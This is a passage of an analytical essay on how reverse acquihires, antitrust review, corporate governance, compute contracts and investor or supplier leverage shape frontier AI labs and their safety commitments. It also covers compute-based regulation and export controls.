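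Structuring a deal this way doesn't fully protect companies from antitrust review. Under a federal regulation, the antitrust agencies must disregard any device that companies use to avoid the reporting duty and look at the substance of the deal. Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which bans acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, also applies to deals that companies didn't have to report. But an agency has to find out about an unreported deal on its own, usually after the staff have moved, and then argue that the license and job offers together amounted to a merger.

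Britain's Competition and Markets Authority made that argument about an early case in September 2024, when it decided that Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of the startup Inflection, together with a license, amounted to a merger it could review. It then cleared the deal because it saw no threat to competition.

Nvidia sometimes buys companies outright. PYMNTS reported in 2026 that Nvidia was to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. So it probably chose licenses for Groq and Poolside deliberately, though a buyer might also prefer a license because it doesn't want the startup's other staff, customers and debts.

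### The main deals

Most of the dates and terms below come from a letter that Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) published in February, in which she and two other senators asked the antitrust agencies to investigate. The Groq price comes from Nvidia's accounts, and the Enfabrica and Poolside prices come from press reports.

| Deal | Date | Price | Form | Who moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Inflection | March 2024 | $650 million | License | Co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and most of the staff |
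| Amazon–Adept | June 2024 | Not announced | License | Co-founders and part of the team |
| Google–Character.AI | August 2024 | Not announced | License | Co-founders |
| Meta–Scale AI | June 2025 | $14.3 billion | 49 percent stake | Chief executive Alexandr Wang and other senior staff |
| Google–Windsurf | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Non-exclusive license | Two co-founders and the research team |
| Nvidia–Enfabrica | September 2025 | About $900 million | License | Chief executive and other staff |
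| Nvidia–Groq | December 2025 | $17 billion | Non-exclusive license | Founder, president and other staff |
| Nvidia–Poolside | August 2026 | $6 billion, plus $1 billion for a stake | Non-exclusive license | Job offers to 109 staff |

The Wall Street Journal later put Google's payment for Character.AI at $2.7 billion. Several outlets and the senators put Nvidia's payment for Groq at $20 billion, the figure CNBC reported when the companies announced the deal. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) summarises Nvidia's annual filing, which records $13 billion at closing and another $4 billion within a year. At the end of April 2026, Nvidia (2026) still listed $3.957 billion as owing for the license. The $3 billion gap between the reported price and the filing may be pay for the people who moved, since accounting rules treat money that depends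 on staying in a job as wages and exclude it from the purchase price. Nvidia hasn't explained the difference.

### What the prices pay for

Only four of the eight startups, Inflection, Adept, Character.AI and Poolside, mainly trained their own models. Groq designed chips, Enfabrica made equipment for linking chips together, Windsurf sold a coding tool, and Scale AI sold training data. The two largest payments went to the chip designer and the data supplier, so neither is much evidence of the price of a better algorithm.

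Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI's shares, which implies a value of about $29 billion for the whole company. Meta still owns those shares, so an unknown fraction of the $14.3 billion was the price of Wang's services. The deal also damaged the company Meta had invested in. According to the senators, Google, Scale's largest customer, left along with many others because they now regarded Scale as part of a competitor. Scale cut 200 employees within weeks and stopped working with 500 contractors.

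Nvidia's accounts for Groq come closest to itemising what a buyer paid for. Nvidia recorded $2.5 billion of the price as developed technology and $14.4 billion, or 85 percent, as goodwill. Goodwill is whatever remains of a purchase price after accountants have valued everything they can identify separately. Accounting rules don't let a company list a skilled workforce as a separate asset, so the goodwill includes the value of the engineers. It also includes whatever Nvidia expects to earn by combining Groq's designs with its own products, and any benefit from facing a weaker competitor. The 85 percent therefore doesn't measure the value of the engineers alone.

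The goodwill entry also suggests that Nvidia got something closer to a company than to a license, because American accounting rules let a company record goodwill only when it acquires a business. An Nvidia spokesperson told the press in December, "We haven't acquired Groq," according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Acquires Tech and Talent From Inference Chip Maker Groq*. The entry and the statement can both be correct, because accountants count a working team and its technology as a business even if no shares change hands.

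The fall in Groq's valuation gives a rough estimate of what the company lost in the deal. Investors valued it at $6.9 billion in September 2025, according to Daily Journal's *Tech giants sidestep antitrust scrutiny with 'reverse acquihires' to snag AI talent* (2026). In August 2026, after the deal, it raised money at $3.5 billion. Groq could still use all of its technology, so the $3.4 billion fall mostly reflects the loss of people and the arrival of Nvidia as a competitor with the same designs. The comparison is crude because the market for such chips changed a lot in those eleven months and Nvidia itself invested in the later round. Even so, Nvidia paid about five times the amount by which Groq's value fell. Most of the price probably reflects what Groq's people and designs were worth to Nvidia in particular, which has a large customer base and a market position to protect.

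In a letter to Nvidia's chief executive, Warren and Blumenthal (2026) argue that although others can in principle license Groq's technology too, Groq will find it harder to improve its designs once its key engineers have left, so a license to them will be worth less every year. On this account, much of a research team's value lies in its ability to produce the next version. This supports the view that skilled people are scarce more than the view that ideas already written down are scarce.

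### A price per person

Poolside is the best case for calculating a price per person, because it trained models and the number of job offers is public. Dividing $6 billion by the 109 offers gives about $55 million each, which is eleven years of pay for a star researcher on $5 million a year, or more than 150 years for a junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic.

The figure is unreliable. Poolside's staff may turn down Nvidia's offers, and if only 80 accept, the price per person rises to $75 million even though Nvidia gets less for its money. The calculation also assigns no value to the software, but Nvidia says it is paying for the license, and Poolside spent more than three years developing the software it covers.

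| Share of the $6 billion that pays for people | Price per person |
|---|---|
| All of it | $55 million |
| Half | $27.5 million |
| A tenth | $5.5 million |

The companies have an incentive to call the payment a license fee whatever it is for, so their description can't settle which row is right. An average also hides how unevenly talent is spread. If all $6 billion were for people, but Nvidia would have paid half of it for nine of them, those nine would be worth $333 million each and the other hundred $30 million each. The money goes to Poolside, which plans to give it to its investors, and Nvidia will pay the staff salaries and shares on top. Employees who own part of Poolside may get some of the payout as shareholders, but an engineer who joined last year will probably get very little.

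### Scarce ideas or scarce compute

Buyers may be paying these prices because good teams are hard to find, or the teams may be selling because they can't afford the chips to carry on alone. Poolside fits the second explanation well. According to Gear Live's *Nvidia Just Paid $6 Billion for a Startup It Didn’t Buy*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report on the investor letter, Poolside had six weeks at the end of 2025 to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 chips. It missed the deadline and lost the cluster. Eight months later it agreed to hand over much of its staff.

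But Nvidia then paid three times the sum that Poolside had failed to raise. If skilled teams were plentiful and Poolside was just broke, Nvidia could have waited and hired the engineers one by one. A shortage of skilled teams therefore helps explain why buyers pay so much, even though teams sell partly because they lack compute.

Nash's bargaining formula shows how they combine. Suppose a team is worth $3 billion on its own without a cluster and $9 billion inside a company with plenty of chips. Splitting the surplus equally gives a price of $6 billion. If the team had its own cluster and was worth $7 billion alone, the price would be $8 billion, and the founders might well have preferred to stay independent rather than sell for an extra $1 billion. If the buyer could assemble an equally good team elsewhere for $4 billion, it would pay at most that. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate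 that the price is high only when the buyer has few alternatives, and that the seller's lack of chips lowers it.

Inflection seems to have had a weak bargaining position. It had raised about $1.3 billion at a $4 billion valuation less than a year before its deal with Microsoft, according to a legal analysis published by the National Association of Attorneys General in September 2026. The $650 million license fee was about a sixth of that valuation and half of the money raised. Groq, by contrast, got about two and a half times its latest valuation. Its bargaining position was strong for reasons that have little to do with algorithms. It had a working chip, and customers were looking for alternatives to Nvidia.

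An auction between several companies that all have plenty of chips would be a cleaner test. Competing buyers would push the price towards what the team is worth to the second-highest bidder, and the sellers' lack of compute would hardly matter. Public accounts of the Poolside deal mention no rival bid.

### Researchers who leave to found companies

People also move from large labs to startups, and investors have backed some of them generously. Mira Murati's Thinking Machines raised about $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion, before releasing a major product. Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence reached a valuation of $32 billion the same year with no product.

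These valuations are better evidence than reverse acquihire prices that people are scarce, because a company a few months old has no customers, no valuable software and no market position that a buyer might want to eliminate. Investors are paying for the founders' reputations and for what the founders remember about how large training runs work. If compute were all that mattered, the same investors could buy chips and hire anyone to use them.

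Two things weaken this evidence. First, much of the money has to be spent on compute, so the investors are funding both inputs. Second, an investor in 2026 knows that a large company may pay billions to license a struggling startup's technology. Poolside's investors will get $6 billion back even though the company had run out of time to buy its chips. The prospect of such a payout raises the valuation of every new lab with famous founders, so startup valuations and acquihire prices aren't independent.

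Many founders have returned to large companies. Jonathan Ross helped design Google's AI chips, left to found Groq and now works for Nvidia. Mustafa Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought, then started Inflection and moved to Microsoft. Noam Shazeer, an inventor of the Transformer, left Google to found Character.AI and returned to Google as part of the license deal. Several senior people have left Thinking Machines for OpenAI. For these researchers, a startup was partly a way to return to a large company on much better terms.

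Anthropic is the major exception, because its founders stayed independent and built a frontier lab. Its success might persuade many researchers to try the same. Its case is also a reason to be careful about generalising from the deals in the table, which includes only startups that sold. The table leaves out founders who ran out of money without finding a buyer and those who are still going.

Founding a company is a real outside option for a researcher in a dispute with a lab, and it doesn't require joining a rival. But it is mostly open to people investors already recognise.

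### What happens to safety

When one company buys another in the usual way, it takes over the contracts, lawsuits and promises along with the staff. In a reverse acquihire, these stay with the startup. The legal analysis quotes Forbes, which described the Groq deal as a way to get the team and the technology "without inheriting every loose end in the corporate attic". The obligations left behind can include safety commitments and responsibility for harmful products.

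When staff move to another company, they are no longer covered by the voluntary commitments they wrote at the old one. This made no practical difference when most of Inflection's staff moved to Microsoft, because both companies were among the seven that had given the White House the same voluntary safety commitments eight months earlier, in July 2023. But a team that moved from a startup with a strict testing policy to a buyer with a loose one would come under the buyer's policy, and the startup might no longer have the people to carry out its own. A full purchase wouldn't guarantee much either, because the new owner could rewrite a voluntary policy the next day. The form of the deal matters more for legally binding obligations.

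Character.AI shows how uncertain liability can be after a reverse acquihire. In August 2024, Google hired the co-founders of the startup, which runs chatbots that play characters, and licensed its technology. In October, the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy who had killed himself sued the startup, both founders and Google. Google argued that it was a separate company and had not built the product. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of the claims go ahead, including claims against Google. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court has given a final answer on whether a company that hires a product's makers and licenses its technology is liable for harm the product causes.

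A more practical worry is that the payout could leave a startup without the money to compensate people harmed by its product. Poolside intends to distribute its $6 billion within about sixteen months, and anyone who sued after that would face a much poorer company. Groq and Poolside both kept enough money to stay in business, but a startup that lost its team and paid out everything would leave its users with nobody to hold responsible.

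Startup leaders who move to the buyer gain authority they can use for safety. Suleyman became Microsoft's top AI executive, and Meta put Wang in charge of a new superintelligence lab. Both gained control of far more compute than they had at their startups, and an executive who cares about safety can do a lot with it. But their employer can take that authority away. They had the most bargaining power before they signed, when the buyer badly wanted the deal and they could still refuse, so that was the time to ask for a share of compute for safety research or the right to publish test results. The terms that Dina reports for Poolside are about money, staff and software.

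Engineers in the middle of the team have much less say, because the founders and investors negotiate and the staff get an offer. Still, 109 people who already know each other and arrive at the same time could more easily act together than 109 separate recruits if they disagreed with Nvidia about something serious.

The Groq deal may affect labs more by reducing their choice of chip suppliers than by moving staff. Warren and Blumenthal write that OpenAI was considering Groq's chips as an alternative to Nvidia's for some tasks, and that the talks ended after Nvidia's deal. OpenAI then agreed to take three gigawatts of dedicated capacity from Nvidia for running its models. OpenAI might have bought that capacity anyway, but losing an alternative supplier weakens a lab's bargaining position with the supplier it has.

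### What regulators have done

American regulators have examined these deals almost since they began, with little result. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an investigation into Microsoft and Inflection in 2024 and made informal inquiries about Amazon and Adept. The Justice Department later began examining whether Google had structured the Character.AI deal to avoid scrutiny. In January 2026 the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency was "beginning to examine these acqui-hires" as a group, to make sure companies were not using them to get around merger review, according to a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis.

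In a letter on 4 February, Senators Warren, Ron Wyden and Richard Blumenthal called the Scale AI, Windsurf and Groq deals de facto mergers and urged the FTC and the Justice Department to block or reverse any that broke antitrust law. In March, Warren and Blumenthal asked Nvidia why it had not bought Groq outright, what share of Groq's workforce it had hired and who would own the chip designs, and requested answers by 3 April.

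The Justice Department opened an investigation of the Groq deal soon after Nvidia announced it, according to Reuters' September report *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026), which cites the New York Times. The department has sent Nvidia a formal request for information. It could fine the company but is unlikely to try to undo the deal. Nvidia's spokesperson called the Groq story "a prime example of the American system working as designed". As of September the investigation had reached no conclusion, and none of the earlier inquiries is publicly known to have ended in a fine or a reversal.

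Part of the difficulty is that, to win under Section 7, an agency would have to show that the startup would probably have become a serious competitor if the buyer had left it alone. The National Association of Attorneys General thinks courts can judge this. In a 1974 coal mining case, the Supreme Court found that a company was a weaker competitor than its sales suggested because its reserves were already committed. The same reasoning could show that a startup is a stronger competitor than its tiny sales suggest. In a 2023 case about cancer tests, an appeals court accepted that companies can compete in research before most of them have anything to sell.

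The analysis also considers how these deals might be defended. A startup may have been about to fail, in which case the deal removed no competitor, and a license can bring a good technology to more customers than its inventors could reach. Poolside, without its cluster, could make the first argument fairly convincingly. It would be harder for Groq, which raised money at a $6.9 billion valuation three months before its deal.

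A fine alone would probably not change how companies behave. The maximum penalty for failing to report a merger was $53,088 a day in 2025. Over the 259 days between the announcement of the Groq deal and the news of the investigation, that comes to about $14 million, less than 0.1% of what Nvidia agreed to pay.

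## Investors, cloud companies and chipmakers

Nvidia also buys shares in the labs that use its chips. In November 2026, Nvidia, Google, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC bought $26 billion of Anthropic shares in a private sale held alongside the company's stock market listing (Anthropic, 2026). A few companies now finance the frontier labs, sell them compute and, in some cases, compete with them.

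Investors, cloud companies and chipmakers can have power over a lab through money, votes or chips. An investor can refuse to put in more money, and a shareholder with votes can help choose the directors, who can replace the chief executive. A supplier can deliver chips late or reserve the next batch for another customer. The size of a company's stake doesn't by itself show how much influence it has, because an investor can own a seventh of a lab without having a vote, and a cloud company with no shares can delay a training run.

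Anthropic is the easiest case to study because it had to publish its arrangements before it listed. The ownership and voting figures in the table come from Anthropic's final prospectus, as reported in Zinner (2026), *Anthropic After the IPO*. The compute figures are the minimum Anthropic must spend under its contracts, as reported in Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

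| Party | Share of the company | General shareholder vote | Directors it elects | Minimum compute spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' company | None through its special share | 50.1% | 3 of 7 | None |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | None | 4 of 7 | None |
| Ordinary shareholders | Most of the rest | 49.9% | None on their own | None |
| Amazon | 14.6% | None | None | $110.0 billion to April 2036 |
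| Google | 13.4% | None | None | $121.3 billion to July 2033 |

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This corporate form legally allows directors to put safety ahead of profit but doesn't require it.

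Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold a single Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the general vote and no claim on profits. They also own about 240 million ordinary shares each, and together these make up roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would leave them with about 2 percent of Anthropic and still a majority of the general vote. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most founders can't agree, the share's votes split the same way as the ordinary shareholders' votes. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

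The founders say they are keeping control because they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to the Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026). People familiar with the plan told The Information that it was meant to insulate the founders from outside shareholder pressure. Amazon, Google and the other business partners hold Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but generally no vote. Before the listing, holders of voting preferred shares elected one director. The general vote now decides that seat, so outside investors, who put in about $120 billion, have lost the right to choose a director.

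The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four directors. It has places for five trustees, who choose their own successors and serve renewable one-year terms. At the time of the October filing, the four trustees were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that this looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

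*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust has no say in strategy or day-to-day management. Trustees who think a model is too dangerous to release can't stop the release themselves, but they can replace directors, who can then overrule or dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, but he was back within five days because the staff and Microsoft sided with him. The trust could face the same problem.

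The trust's majority also depends on filling its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that in early October one of the trust's four seats was vacant and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties. He would therefore have decided any three-to-three board vote.

Employees have a small formal role. Non-founder employees hold Class E shares, which carry votes on a few matters, and lose them if they join a competitor. Mowshowitz writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees could therefore block such a move by withholding their votes, but they couldn't use these votes to make the founders adopt a stricter policy.

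### Who controls OpenAI

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and its business became OpenAI Group, another public benefit corporation. OpenAI said at the time that the Foundation would own about 26 percent of the business, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the rest. The Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can remove them at any time, so Microsoft became the largest single shareholder but got no right to appoint directors.

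Delaware's attorney general, who had to review the change, set conditions that give the Foundation more direct power over safety than Anthropic's trust has. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order OpenAI to halt the release of a model. On safety and security questions, the business's directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The main weakness is that almost the same people sat on the boards of the Foundation and the business at first. A committee drawn from the board that oversees the company's growth may be reluctant to halt the release of its most important product.

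Microsoft's influence came more from compute than from its shares. Close to half of OpenAI's reported costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. As part of the restructuring, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to be OpenAI's compute provider, which made it easier for OpenAI to find other suppliers and strengthened its bargaining position. But OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and it can't spend that money on a competing supplier.

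### What a compute contract adds

Anthropic has signed for about $895 billion of compute and infrastructure, including at least $276 billion from Google, Amazon and Microsoft. It must pay these three companies their minimums whether or not it uses the capacity. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), it can leave only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the problem, though it can also cancel Microsoft capacity that never arrives.

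Under a long contract, the supplier can't easily threaten to cut the lab off, because it has promised to deliver, and the lab can't threaten to leave. But the supplier still has some discretion over timing and over who gets any extra capacity. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs", according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Microsoft told investors in October that some of the chips it rents from others were arriving late. A lab that has to wait can't easily tell whether its supplier is short of chips or is serving itself first.

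A supplier's threat to cut off a customer is stronger when the contract is easy to end. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on capacity from SpaceX, which also competes with it in AI, in a deal that runs into 2029. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. The payments should reach $3.1 billion a month, nearly as much as Anthropic's average monthly spending on all compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. PitchBook (2026) estimated before the filing that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. If other suppliers had no spare chips, Anthropic would lose more from being unable to train models and serve customers.

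The minimum payments also affect what a slowdown would cost. Sean calculates that the Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimums average about $34 billion a year, so a lab that left all that capacity idle for six months would still owe about $17 billion. But a lab that stopped training a risky model could use the same chips for safety research or for customers, as OpenAI did with most of the chips it took off its Astra models. The disclosed payment terms don't penalise a lab for using more of its chips for safety.

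Much of the suppliers' financing also depends on Anthropic's growth. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity. Google's remaining $10 billion depends partly on revenue targets, which Anthropic says it has usually exceeded. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as Anthropic deployed AMD chips. Broadcom offers $42 billion in notes that can cover only rent on Broadcom's own equipment, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. The interest rate rises to 13 percent on notes issued during what the contract calls a breach period.

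None of the reported conditions concerns safety. But the public versions of these agreements have large parts blacked out, including Google's revenue targets. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, found 18 relationships between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, only four of which both sides named in their filings. So outsiders can see that the financing favours growth, but they can't rule out other conditions.

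### When the supplier is also an owner and a rival

Google owns 13.4 percent of Anthropic, rents it chips, offers it financing and uses its models. It also trains Gemini, which competes with Anthropic's Claude. Cloud companies sell Anthropic's models, and their marketplaces brought in 48 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). A cloud company could therefore pressure a lab by limiting its sales as well as its access to chips.

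These roles give Google conflicting interests. Suppose a safety measure would delay a Claude model and reduce Anthropic's value by $10 billion, including $1.34 billion of Google's stake. If more than $1.34 billion of the lost value moved to Gemini, Google would gain overall, and Anthropic would still owe it the minimum payments for compute. Google would then have a commercial reason to urge Anthropic to be cautious, which would give Anthropic a reason to distrust the advice. If customers instead used less AI or switched to OpenAI, Google would lose along with Anthropic.

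Amazon and Microsoft face similar trade-offs. Amazon has invested $18 billion in Anthropic and will receive at least $110 billion from it over ten years, so it benefits from Anthropic's growth as both an owner and a supplier. The non-voting shares probably also help these companies argue to antitrust regulators that they don't control a competitor. A threat to withhold chips unless Anthropic delayed a release would weaken that argument, even if the motive was safety.

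A supplier to the whole industry would be in a better position, because labs couldn't escape its conditions by switching to a rival. Nvidia sells to most of the frontier labs, but it also publishes its own models and profits when labs spend more. Its leverage is also limited because labs can use other chips. Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, and has built software that decides which work runs on which chips, although this took years of investment. TSMC manufactures most of these chips, so it could hurt every lab at once. But it has no obvious commercial reason to set safety terms, and enforcing them would mean turning down orders from its largest customers.

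Anthropic is trying to depend less on the cloud companies through a program called Anthropic Direct. Partners will provide the buildings and power and run the data centers, and Anthropic will lease the computing equipment for about $125 billion over five years. This should give companies that compete with Anthropic in AI less power over it. It will also make Anthropic more dependent on Broadcom, which supplies equipment and offers to finance the rent.

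### Have investors or suppliers used their power over safety?

No major investor or supplier is widely known to have threatened to withhold money or chips from a frontier lab unless the lab did more for safety. The closest examples come from when the labs were small. In 2017 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, hoping to influence its approach to safety, and the funder's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. In 2021 Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic.

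Both investors used money to gain a say or to support a lab they preferred, and neither had to threaten anyone. Anthropic's listing and private sale raised nearly a thousand times as much as the round Tallinn led. When $100 million was a lot of money for a lab, investors who cared mainly about safety could make a difference to it. Few could now provide enough that a lab would notice if they stopped.

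Large investors haven't always punished a lab for taking a costly stand. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026. Google agreed to buy about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in March, and Amazon about $5 billion in April. Whatever they said in private, the dispute didn't stop them from investing more. The dispute may have been too small to matter to them, since Anthropic's sales to companies were growing very quickly.

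The best evidence that suppliers push for speed is that their financing conditions reward a lab for deploying more chips and earning more. But Zinner cautions that having a contractual right does not prove that a supplier has used it to pressure Anthropic. A lab may also have set itself the same targets without any pressure.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay, argues that Anthropic's safety policy loosened as the company's valuation rose. The original 2023 policy implied that Anthropic would pause in some circumstances. A revision in October 2024 replaced some clear numerical limits with vaguer thresholds, and the rating group SaferAI lowered the company's risk-management score from 2.2 to 1.9. Later changes included removing the pause provision in early 2026. According to the essay, Anthropic's valuation was higher at each step.

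This is weak evidence that investors caused the changes. Anthropic's valuation rose so quickly in those years that almost any revision, including one that made the policy stricter, would have come at a higher valuation. The first version also let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers refused to match them, which suggests it was worried about competitors from the start. Investors might still have contributed indirectly, because a company that has raised more money has more expectations to meet.

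### Will public shareholders weaken safety commitments?

Anthropic's revenue could fall much faster than the company could cut its costs. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80 percent of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay by usage, and that many can reduce their use or leave at short notice. Anthropic told investors that it must expand revenue rapidly to meet its compute commitments. If a competitor releases a better model while Anthropic is still testing its own, customers can switch within weeks, but Anthropic still owes the same amount for compute.

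Public shareholders can't vote the founders out, but they can push down the share price by selling. That would reduce the value of employees' pay, make it easier for rivals to hire them and make it more expensive to issue new shares. Before the filing, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put increasing pressure on the company's unusual governance.

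Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus shows the effect of writing for investors. He argues that it plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also takes it to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the whole industry does, and that it will lose to rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own research. The listing probably didn't create the condition on slowing down, since Anthropic had already been asking for a coordinated slowdown. But telling investors that the business depends on automating research will make it harder for Anthropic to hold back later.

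The share price hasn't shown that investors object to Anthropic's safety mission. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that the company's status as a public benefit corporation could lead some investors to discount the stock. Two days before trading began, Anthropic expected a price between $70 and $78. It sold more shares than planned, at $83. Buyers knew they would have almost no control and that the prospectus described existential risks. The price might have been higher without the special shares and the trust, but any discount didn't stop the shares from selling above the expected range.

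The opposite case is that a listed company has more to lose from an accident. Customers who can leave at short notice can do so after a serious safety failure, while the company still has to pay for compute. Staff with valuable shares also have a reason to want to avoid such a failure. American securities law lets investors sue over false or misleading statements in a prospectus, so a company that describes its safety practices to investors and then doesn't follow them can face a lawsuit as well as criticism.

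Investor pressure works best for harms that fall on the company and its customers. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports a warning in the prospectus that a catastrophic AI accident would be too large for any single insurer, and possibly for the whole insurance industry, to cover. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so they bear only part of the cost of a very large disaster.

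Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss is at most $10 billion. A $20 billion safety measure that removed the risk would be worthwhile for society but not for the shareholders. If the accident would instead cause $500 billion of damage, the shareholders could in principle bear all of it, and the measure would be worth buying if it removed a risk of more than 4 percent. Liability therefore gives companies much better reasons to prevent ordinary accidents than catastrophes.

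Concern for its reputation can also discourage a company from taking a stand. The prospectus says the Pentagon dispute could harm Anthropic's reputation and lead customers to delay purchases, no matter how the court cases end. Some customers may trust a company more because it refused, but others will worry about buying from a supplier the government has labelled a risk.

### If labs need more compute, or less

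When a lab needs more compute, it usually depends more on its chip suppliers. How much its customers pay determines whether it also depends more on investors. Zinner reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were about double its revenue in the first half of 2025, so it needed investors to cover much of the bill. A year later the company was using far more compute and its compute bill had grown, but these costs had fallen to 55 percent of revenue, so it depended less on new investment.

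The listing reduced that dependence further. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. Together, these sums are about three and a half times the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the following twelve months, so no investor can credibly threaten to leave it short of money next year. But its total commitments far exceed its cash, so it will still need customers, and probably lenders, to cover the rest.

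Better algorithms could reduce the need for both capital and chips. If a lab could do its current work with a third of the compute, it could order fewer chips and would have less to lose if a supplier refused to provide them. Much of the saving would take years to reach Anthropic, because its minimum payments to Google and Amazon run until 2033 and 2036. It could end the SpaceX agreements much sooner, because either company can do so with 90 days' notice.

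Labs may not want to use fewer chips, though. Most would rather train a better model with the same number, especially if their competitors have found the same method, and then their dependence on suppliers would hardly change. Efficient methods could give more independence to a new lab with no long contracts, because it could reach a useful level of performance with less outside money. To compete at the frontier, it would still need the large clusters that make many of those methods worthwhile, and it would have to negotiate for them with companies that already own stakes in its rivals.

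## Governments and limits on compute

A supplier that refused to serve a careless lab would probably lose the business to another supplier. A government avoids this problem within its borders because it can bind every lab there with the same rule. But it also has to detect violations, which is much easier for rules about chips than for rules about ideas.

### Why regulators start with chips

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues made the standard case for regulating chips in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They rated the inputs to AI on four properties that matter to a regulator.

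| Input | Easy to detect | Easy to deny to someone | Easy to count | Few suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

A frontier training run needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of power, so it is hard to hide. A few companies also dominate parts of the supply chain. In 2020 TSMC made about 90 percent of the most advanced chips manufactured for other companies. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Nvidia designed more than 90 percent of the graphics chips in data centres. Labs now have alternatives to Nvidia, but TSMC makes most of those chips too.

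An algorithm, by contrast, is hard to contain because it can be sent by email. A finished model is almost as hard, since anyone who gets the weights can run a copy on relatively few chips. Sastry and colleagues therefore argue that governments need rules about training models as well as releasing them.

They suggest that governments could require cloud companies to identify their customers and report very large jobs, steer chips towards beneficial uses, or require several parties to approve a risky training run before the chips will carry it out. They disagree about which of these ideas are desirable, and warn that controls on compute could threaten privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate power. Some dangerous models also need very little compute. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold took only about 10^20 operations, and that similar tools could help someone develop biological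 weapons.

### The rules in force

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a ban on training any AI system with more than an agreed amount of compute. No government has adopted such a ban. Under existing laws, a developer that exceeds a compute threshold takes on extra duties but can still train the model.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made companies notify the government before very large training runs, report big clusters and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The model's developer must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers of models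 trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish a safety framework. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in implementing the law to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

California's compute threshold may already be too high, since most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 fall below it. The law could still cover Anthropic because of a larger model.

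Export controls are the main rules that withhold compute. The US has required a licence to sell its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a chip one generation behind its best, if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. The next month, the Commerce Department began considering such sales case by case.

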